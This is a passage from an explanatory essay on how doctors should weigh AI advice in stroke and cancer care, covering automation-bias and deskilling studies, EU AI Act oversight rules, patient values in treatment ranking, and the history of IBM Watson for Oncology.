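The rates in the last two rows are invented, and a doctor will rarely know the real ones. But she can know what she based her own estimate on, and whether a flaw is somewhere it could have caused the alert. The blur counts as a broken leg only if it is in such a place, so a blur on the other side of the head gives her no reason to discount the alert.

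She also has to decide how high the percentage must be before she calls a specialist. If missing an occlusion is nine times as bad as calling unnecessarily, the two risks balance at a 10% chance of occlusion (0.10 × 9 = 0.90 × 1), and she should call when the chance is higher. All three results in the table are well above 10%. Even if she doubts the alert, she can send the images to the thrombectomy centre and arrange an ambulance while someone repeats the blurred scan. She then gets the human opinion that Kempt and Nagel require without delaying the transfer.

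The same reasoning applies when the software raises no alert. If the doctor puts the chance at 70% after her examination, the lack of an alert divides the odds by nine and lowers the chance to about 21%, which is still twice the level at which she should call.

### A disputed regimen

An oncologist who disagrees with a program about a regimen can't do this calculation. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a correct answer to test against, and usually nobody knows which of two reasonable regimens would have been better for a particular patient. A model's rate of agreement with tumour boards can't establish which would have been better.

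Suppose an oncologist has time to investigate a disagreement with a language model. The model recommends a regimen with an anthracycline, which can damage the heart, but she prefers one without it because an ultrasound showed that her patient's heart pumps weakly. She can check whether she entered the ultrasound result and, if not, run the case again with it. If the recommendation changes, they disagreed only because the model lacked that result. If it stays the same, she can check whether the trials behind the regimen included patients with weak hearts, and ask a cardiologist how dangerous the drug would be for her patient.

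After that she can take the case to the tumour board. The rule of disagreement adds little work here, because many hospitals hold these meetings anyway. The board should reach its own view before it sees the model's output, as the members did in the head and neck cancer test. Otherwise the board may simply defer to the model and add no independent check.

If the tumor board and the AI model agree, the oncologist should be as cautious as when two opinions are based on the same scan. The board and the model have probably learned from the same guidelines and trials, so both may be wrong where those are out of date.

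Sometimes the guideline supports one regimen and the program another, and the oncologist can't tell which is right. Funer and Wiesing foresee that she may see no option but to show both to the patient and let the patient choose which source to follow. This is reasonable if the choice is between a slightly better chance of survival and a lower risk of lasting nerve damage, because the patient knows which matters more to her. But if the question is whether a trial's results apply to people with weak hearts, the oncologist should answer it, because she is better placed to do so even if her answer is uncertain.

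### How much authority to give the AI

Hospitals also have to decide in advance what an AI may do before a human checks its output. Kempt and Nagel use a five-level scale from the American cardiologist Eric Topol to describe how much authority a system has. The scale doesn't determine how much authority a system should have. At the lowest level, software only supplies information. At the second, it answers part of the question, as a clot detector does. At the third, it makes a complete diagnosis under a doctor's supervision. At the fourth, it gathers the evidence itself and leaves doctors only the treatment decision. At the fifth, it makes that decision too.

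The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who bases decisions on evidence should follow an AI that outperforms her, although they feared that this would undermine patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one of the things that matter in choosing a treatment.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has generally described AI as an aid to the doctor. Its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls AI "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment". Physicians Practice (2026) reported that the AMA's delegates voted in June 2026 to work towards standards for the evidence behind decision support. The AMA has also listed five enduring responsibilities of physicians. One is to demonstrate and promote clinical judgment, according to the Digital Medicine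 Society's *Defining the Physician’s Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*.

On October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework that leaves more room for AI to act. It covers agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps without a human directing each one, where such systems perform clinical functions. A *National Law Review* article co-written by Aarathi Kallur quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework binds nobody. It asks health care providers to settle four things:

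- what clinical function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting
- what evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails
- what it may do, and under what human or institutional oversight
- who is accountable for its risks and outcomes

The more harm a failure could do, the more rigorous the review of the evidence should be. Providers should keep reviewing the evidence and the AI's permitted scope after they start using it.

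The framework's approach also works for simpler tools, and it leads to different conclusions for stroke and chemotherapy. The accuracy studies and the Houston trial reasonably support letting a clot detector alert the stroke team before any doctor has opened the scan. They don't justify letting the software rule out an occlusion on its own, since it misses about one in ten. A language model that researchers have compared only with tumour boards might list options for a board to consider, but nothing yet supports letting it order a regimen.

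If a clot detector's authority depends on its performance, that authority should also shrink when an update or a new scanner makes the detector less accurate. A small hospital sees too few occlusions to notice the drop quickly, so hospitals would have to pool their results to find out in time.

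## How working with AI changes doctors' decisions and skills

Most hospitals let AI advise and leave the decision to a doctor, who signs for the treatment. She is making the decision herself only if, had the advice been wrong, something about the patient would have led her to choose differently. Otherwise, the AI's output determined the treatment. A single case in which a doctor agrees with correct advice can't show whether she would have rejected wrong advice, so researchers study many decisions in which some of the advice is wrong.

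Doctors can err by following wrong advice from an AI program or by rejecting right advice. The first error is called automation bias if they had evidence against the advice, and the second is called underuse. A study that counts only one of these errors can make bad habits look good, because doctors can avoid the first by ignoring all advice and the second by always following it.

Average accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose that in 100 cases, a doctor is wrong and the program right in 15, while the doctor is right and the program wrong in 5. If she accepts two-thirds of the good corrections and gives in to 40% of the bad ones, the number of cases she gets right changes by:

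15 × 2/3 − 5 × 2/5 = 10 − 2 = +8

With a weaker program, the numbers might be 6 and 15 instead of 15 and 5. The same habits would then cost her two correct answers:

6 × 2/3 − 15 × 2/5 = 4 − 6 = −2

A rise in average accuracy doesn't establish that doctors can tell good advice from bad, because it may mean only that the program was usually right.

### Experiments with language models

One of the newest experiments measured both errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

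Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. When a physician had started with a wrong answer and CORA's was right, she switched to it 64% of the time. When she had started with a right answer and CORA's was wrong, she kept her own 65% of the time. Both habits varied greatly with what she thought of the citations:

| | Accepted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
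|---|---|---|
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians often failed to notice when a passage discussed the right disease and the right drug but did not establish the answer. An oncologist could make the same mistake if a model recommended a regimen and cited a real trial of it in women whose cancer was more advanced than her patient's.

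The column about wrong advice covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which citations seemed convincing, so physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more likely both to see support in the citations and to change their answers. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look alone might explain some of the improvement.

Other researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's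 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the first group's scores on the cases with errors were about 28 points lower. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI.

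In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 American physicians on written cases with no planted errors. They customised GPT-4 to list where it and the physician disagreed and to criticise each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and 82% or 85% with the model, depending on whether they answered before or after seeing its analysis. The model alone scored 87%, which was not clearly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

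That is an improvement on the first trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a later trial by Goh's group, GPT-4 helped physicians make decisions about patients' care, but they took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

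Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial and credit the improvement to their customised version. Experience may also have helped, since about a third of the participants in 2024 had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial. Nobody randomised physicians between the two set-ups, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Physicians with a model still don't clearly beat the model alone, and the same is true outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, especially in decision tasks. A person who can't tell which of a good program's outputs are wrong will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, much like the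 experts Meehl and his colleagues described, who made too many exceptions to a formula.

### Reading scans and tissue samples

Studies that plant errors in AI advice show how doctors respond when the advice is wrong, but overstate how often that happens. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, the researchers judged that a pathologist had adopted the model's error and done worse as a result. Those 12 cases are 0.2% of all AI-assisted observations and 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A hospital needs the first percentage to estimate total harm, while the second indicates how well pathologists protected patients when the model was wrong.

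Errors were more common in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested how medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Laboratories need enough tumour cells for the genetic tests that help oncologists choose cancer drugs. The experts made 560 estimates with AI advice. In 67 of them, they followed the AI and moved their first estimate across a 25% cut-off. These switches were right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Time pressure made the estimates less accurate but did not make wrong switches more frequent.

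In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, by how suspicious they looked (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
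|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists weren't using a real AI product, so the figures describe how they responded to supposed AI advice and can't be applied directly to hospitals. But doctors were accepting wrong output from machines long before it was called AI. In an older study of automated heart tracings, which *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

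AI can also mislead doctors by failing to warn them of a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. They looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. If stroke doctors behave the same way, a clot detector that gives no alert could make them search the arteries less carefully.

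Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's information less weight than their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

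In the earlier stroke calculation, a doctor who had only examined the patient should have multiplied the odds by nine after an alert. A doctor who underweighted the alert might, for example, only have tripled them. Tripling was correct for a doctor who had already read the same scan, but one who treated the alert as independent of that reading would have multiplied by nine. A doctor who makes both mistakes may end up near the right answer by accident.

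*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (2024), by Yu, Moehring and colleagues, examined which of 140 radiologists AI helped. Neither years of experience, specialty nor previous use of AI reliably predicted who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI. They could both be right, because an experienced radiologist who resists wrong advice may also resist right advice and gain nothing overall. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians tended to gain less from AI, though not consistently. A hospital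 would therefore have to measure whether its senior doctors catch the errors and its juniors get the benefit, rather than assume so.

Doctors are likely to defer to a stroke alert because of the conditions in which they receive it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A doctor on night duty who can't read an angiogram has to wake someone who can to check an alert. The Houston trial and the English evaluation measured treatment times and thrombectomy rates, not how often doctors followed a wrong alert or stopped looking when there was no alert, so the size of the problem in stroke care is inferred from other kinds of scan.

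An oncologist rarely learns which of two reasonable chemotherapy regimens would have been better, so she and her hospital cannot count either error directly.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough might get worse at working without it, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had the tool could fail to acquire the skill in the first place. A doctor who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, and her hospital may have records of her earlier performance. The trainee's problem is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare against.

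The evidence that caused the most concern came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses these figures.

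This finding may have causes other than deskilling. The patients before and after were different, and no comparison group of centres went without AI throughout. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with the AI switched on, they found growths in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. A loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that, so something else about the patients or the work had probably changed.

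The study also tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

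| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group did clearly better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling in Poland may have been temporary. Another study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use AI to detect growths. A habit like that might persist into the next examination without AI but disappear after months without the software.

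The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling. A few of them also did very few examinations after the AI was removed, in one case only 14.

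Early evidence on trainees is more encouraging than feared. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but the result is plausible because trainees can look at each growth the software marks and learn what they missed.

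Trainees could learn in a similar way from a clot detector that marks the artery, if they have to examine the scan before seeing the mark. They can't learn this way from a regimen drafted by a language model, because the draft doesn't show whether they would have chosen better. An oncology trainee who always starts with the model's draft might learn to edit reasonable plans without learning to make one. The colonoscopy studies can't test this, because spotting a growth is a much narrower skill than choosing a treatment.

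### Which remedies work

Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This safeguard has had disappointing results so far. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored 82% overall and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did clearly better, by 8.9 points. In the CORA experiment, physicians answered first but still gave up a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

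The order also affected the model. When the physician answered first, the model received her answer along with the case, and its own list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it received only the case. Instructing the model to disregard her answer did not fully prevent the effect. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore leave the doctor's answer out of the prompt. Recording her first answer is still useful, because without it nobody can tell afterwards which way the AI changed her mind.

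Better evidence supports showing doctors how uncertain an output is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three different language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

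This is the most promising result among the remedies, but the planted errors may make it look better than it is. A person inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. If all the models had learned the same outdated guideline, the light would probably be green even when the advice was wrong. A clot detector that displays its score has the same limit, because the score can indicate high confidence when the network is wrong about a blurred scan.

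Training alone did not prevent the 14-point loss in Pakistan, where every participant had taken the 20-hour course. It may have reduced the loss, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, radiology residents further along in their medical training were much less prone to automation bias. However, the simulation involved only about 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images, and knowledge of radiology takes far longer to acquire than knowledge of AI.

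The Polish study does not support the common suggestion that doctors can preserve their skills by practising regularly without AI. Its doctors were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so if their decline was deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. If the decline had another cause, the study is no evidence that such practice is needed. A stroke centre could easily get better evidence by having its doctors read stored angiograms with known answers once a month without the software. This would reveal any decline without delaying patients' treatment. Oncologists have no known answers to check their decisions against, but a tumour board can keep in practice by deciding before it sees the model's output.

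A radical remedy is to take the doctor out of some decisions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that AI alone could come to provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least in some areas, because doctors would override it when it was right.

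Dividing work between doctors and AI requires knowing in advance which cases the AI can handle. A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI took a cautious approach, in which a radiologist still read every scan. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk from her mammogram, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read the low-risk scans. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found more cancers with AI support, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with 44% fewer readings.

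A stroke centre that let software clear scans without a human reader would save little time, since the urgent cases are those with an alert. It would also lose the chance to find the occlusions the software misses (10 in the earlier example of 1,000 scans). In chemotherapy, the *JAMA* essay's argument depends on evidence that AI alone decides better, and agreement with tumour boards can't provide that evidence. Handing routine cases to AI could also deprive trainees of cases they learn from.

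### What Article 14 requires of the human overseer

The EU AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the harm that high-risk systems can do. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias".

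The evidence above suggests that awareness is a weak protection. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output critically and still followed planted errors. A developer might meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, unless authorities or technical standards require more.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add that the duty falls mainly on developers, although working conditions cause much of the automation bias. A developer can design a clearer alert, but only the hospital decides how many patients one doctor covers at night and whether she can reach a specialist. They propose that the Act's technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI.

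Article 14 allows for this. It requires oversight to match the risks and context of use, and it allows measures that developers build into the system and measures that hospitals put in place. A case-by-case display of uncertainty could be one of the built-in measures. Standards could also require developers to test how often doctors follow the system's wrong outputs and how often they reject its right ones. The Article mentions only over-reliance, so a hospital whose doctors ignored most correct stroke alerts would not obviously breach it.

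The Act demands more than awareness and the power to override when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for medical AI. Such a rule would suit a tumour board, which already brings several doctors together, but in a small hospital at night it could delay the transfer that the stroke alert is meant to speed up.

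## The patient's values and the right to know that AI was used

A doctor can check a program's output carefully, find no errors, and still prescribe a treatment that her patient would have refused if someone had explained the choice properly. In the invented breast cancer example, chemotherapy lowers the risk of a relapse from 12% to 8%, so 4 women in 100 benefit. But all 100 go through the sickness, tiredness and risk of infection, and some are left with lasting numbness in their hands and feet.

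Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a woman thinks a relapse would be compared with the treatment. Chemotherapy lowers her chance of relapse by 4 percentage points, or 1 in 25, so it is worth having if she thinks a relapse is more than 25 times as bad as the treatment.

Suppose a 41-year-old with small children thinks a relapse would be a hundred times as bad as the side effects of chemotherapy. A 70-year-old violinist, who could lose the feeling in her fingertips, thinks it would be ten times as bad. Both understand and believe the figures, but the first should have chemotherapy and the second shouldn't. Real patients make this comparison too, though without putting numbers on it.

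Suppose a program recommends chemotherapy whenever it lowers the risk of relapse by at least 3 percentage points. That cut-off suits a woman who thinks a relapse is about 33 times as bad as the treatment (1 ÷ 0.03). The program would recommend chemotherapy to the violinist too, and improving its risk estimate wouldn't correct this, because the estimate was already right.

### A ranking needs a scale

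In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem with IBM's treatment recommender, Watson for Oncology. Watson sorted treatments into green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. McDougall understood the ranking to be aimed only at maximizing lifespan, but some patients would accept a shorter life to have fewer side effects. She also objected that the screen didn't show doctors or patients that the ranking depended on a value, so they could mistake it for the correct answer.

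McDougall thought that discussing the patient's wishes after the doctor had seen the AI's ranked list of treatments was too late, because the patient would then be reacting to someone else's priorities. She proposed "value-flexible" design, in which the patient's values determine the ranking from the start.

A simple version is easy to build for two regimens. Say that regimen A leaves an 8% risk of relapse and a 2% risk of serious heart damage, while B leaves 9% and 0.5%. If w is how bad the patient considers heart damage compared with a relapse, the program can score each regimen, with a lower score being better:

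score = risk of relapse + w × risk of heart damage

With w at 0, the program ranks the treatments by relapse alone, and A comes first with the lower score, 8 to 9. A woman who considers the two harms equally bad sets w at 1, and B comes first, 9.5 to 10. The order changes when w is two-thirds. Hardly any patient could say whether her w is 0.6 or 0.7, but the oncologist can show her where the order changes and discuss which side of that point she is on.

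In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci rejects McDougall's argument. The first of his three objections is that Watson is machine learning and not AI, which matters little here because Watson ranks by survival either way. He also argues that software with enough data could take account of patients' differing values, and do so better than overworked oncologists. This is hardly an objection, since McDougall wanted to see something close to this built.

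His third and better objection is that Watson gives advice while the doctor and patient make the decision, so the patient's values belong in the decision and not in the advice. He adds that doctors have always offered patients ranked options, and nobody called that a threat from technology. He also suspects that putting the patient's values into the calculation would do harm, because it would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

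A ranked list of treatments is never purely medical advice. A table showing the risk of relapse and heart damage for each regimen comes close, but someone has to decide how much each harm counts before a program can rank the regimens. The formula above largely resolves Di Nucci's worry about opacity, since it keeps the medical estimates separate from the patient's weighting of the harms and shows both. He is right that oncologists also weigh harms without saying so. But a woman can ask her oncologist to explain a preference for one regimen, and another oncologist may prefer a different one, whereas a program applies the same preference in every hospital that buys it.

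In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that Di Nucci had overstated her alarm. She saw in AI both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

Researchers could measure whether ranked advice pushes patients away from what they want. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, borrow a test called value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose a treatment. It measures how often the choice fits what the patient said mattered to her. They also separate two ways software can affect autonomy. The way it presents results may affect how a patient decides, and the way it produces its knowledge may affect how far she can act on her decision.

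In an invented example, 100 women are offered the 4-point benefit, and 60 think it worth the treatment while 40 don't. In ordinary consultations, 50 of the 60 have chemotherapy and 30 of the 40 decline it, so 80 women make a choice that matches their own view. With a program that shows chemotherapy in green, 58 of the 60 have it but only 15 of the 40 decline, so 73 choices match. Treating 83 women instead of 60 would prevent about one more relapse (23 × 0.04). The program would therefore look better in a study that counted only relapses, although seven more women ended up with a choice that didn't suit them. A trial could collect real figures by asking women about their priorities before they see any recommendation.

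The reply that doctors can bring in the patient's values themselves also assumes that they are able to. In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) say that shared decision-making requires a doctor to understand how the patient's condition bears on the possible treatments, have grounds to trust the evidence, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain them so that the patient can take part in the decision. They argue that opaque AI undermines all four, and that a doctor who can't account for its output ends up asking the patient for blind trust.

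Gundersen and Bærøe's argument goes too far for some tools. An oncologist who doesn't know how a program chose a regimen can still find the trial of that regimen and tell her patient how the treatment affected survival, the heart and the nerves. If the program gives only a colour rating and no trial exists, their argument holds, because she has no information about the trade-offs to give her patient.

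### What doctors taught Watson

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in the mid-2010s and described it as drawing on an enormous medical literature. The medical news site STAT investigated in 2017, and Scientific American republished its findings in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The article reports that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Watson searched the literature only for background reading to display beside a recommendation.

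STAT's reporters watched three of those doctors train Watson on bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, which in the surgeon's experience seldom cured such patients. Another was more chemotherapy with radiation. No randomised trial had shown which was better, and the choice depended partly on what a patient would be willing to go through, but the doctors still had to assign colours. Later sessions used real patients' cases, but they trained Watson on the treatments the doctors preferred rather than on how long patients lived.

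McDougall therefore oversimplified slightly in describing Watson's ranking as maximising survival. It reflected whatever balance of survival, side effects and habit a few specialists had struck, and nobody had written that balance down. This strengthens her complaint, since a patient can at least disagree with a stated aim. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, openly called the specialists' influence "a very unapologetic bias". He thought that hospitals with little experience of rare cancers would gain from the judgment of doctors who had treated thousands of patients. That may well be true of their medical judgment, but a doctor in New York doesn't learn from treating tumours what a patient in Seoul would give up to live longer.

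IBM had run no clinical trial to test whether patients did better with Watson, and STAT found no independent study of whether it worked. Andrew Norden, a former IBM executive, said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But a benefit of 4 in 100, unlike a parachute's, can't be seen in a single case, so a trial is needed to detect it.

### How often tumour boards agreed with it

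IBM relied instead on concordance studies, which compared Watson's recommendations with those of doctors. The agreement rates that STAT collected ranged from about 33% at a Danish hospital that decided not to buy the system to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. A program can disagree with doctors for reasons largely unrelated to the competence of either. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that regional guidelines often explained the disagreements in Thailand, and that money was the main reason in a Chinese study.

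The headline rates also depended on what counted as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them gave full details of how Watson had classified the treatment that the tumour board chose:

| Watson's rating of the board's treatment | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
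| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among its options | 110 | 6% |
| Total | 1,738 | 100% |

The first two rows together give 84% agreement, and the first row alone gives 55%. The 84% figure is reasonable for judging whether Watson's list contained an acceptable treatment, but misleading for judging whether a doctor who followed the top recommendation would have chosen the same treatment as the board.

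The same ambiguity probably explains why some figures from India seem inconsistent. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports 90% agreement across 638 breast cancer cases, but only 80% when the cancer had not spread and 45% when it had. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates in both groups, so the 90% must include something the other two figures leave out, most likely the amber options.

In one case in ten, the board chose a treatment that Watson had marked red. Either the board chose against the evidence or Watson was wrong, and a concordance study can't show which. Zhou and colleagues also found that agreement on colorectal cancer was lower for patients over 70 and for those whose illness already limited their daily lives. Older and frailer patients are at greater risk from harsh treatment, so a standard ranking may fit them badly, although their other illnesses could also explain the lower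 agreement.

### The unsafe recommendations

In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on internal slides presented by the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018), the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". They attributed these largely to Watson's training, in which engineers and doctors had used a small number of invented patients and the opinions of a few specialists for each cancer. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that IBM had said the recommendations were based on data from real patients.

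The best-known example was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was part of testing, not advice about a real patient. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, writes that no patients were harmed and that the complaints were two years old, though KFF Health News dates the slides to the previous summer. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. It said 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, the products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and it had released 11 updates in a year.

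An oncologist would probably have caught the bevacizumab error, since the warning is on the drug's label. She would have had more trouble noticing that a green recommendation for a second round of chemotherapy reflected the views of three people in New York on bladder removal. The unsafe advice damaged Watson's reputation more, but the hidden preferences affected far more of its recommendations.

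### What current systems add

Researchers now study language models instead of Watson, but still mostly test them in the same way. In the study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers described earlier, even the best model's average agreement with the tumour board was within the range of Watson's results. Like those results, this agreement gives little indication of whether patients would live longer or better.

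Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, connected GPT-4 to programs that read scans and tissue slides, a database of cancer mutations, and medical guidelines. On 20 realistic cases, accuracy rose from 30.3% for GPT-4 alone to 87.2% with these tools and sources. The combined system cited the relevant guidelines accurately 75.5% of the time, so an oncologist would still have to check the citations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better on the same cases.

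Measuring a model by its agreement with a tumour board leaves out the patient's values, and better models will not fix that. The board usually meets without the patient, so even a model that agrees with it every time has matched a recommendation made before she has said what she wants. Few choices in cancer care depend more on the patient than whether to aim for a cure or for relief of symptoms, yet the small head and neck cancer test scored its models on that choice by whether they matched the doctors' answer.

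Language models have an advantage over Watson because an oncologist can type that her patient plays the violin and fears numbness more than relapse, and ask for the options again. This makes the model value-flexible in a crude way. But she can't see how much weight the model gave to the remark, and, as explained earlier, its written reasons are unreliable evidence of that. It would be safer to have the model list the trials, with the benefit and harm of each regimen, and let the oncologist and patient rank the regimens together.

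### What oncologists and patients say they want

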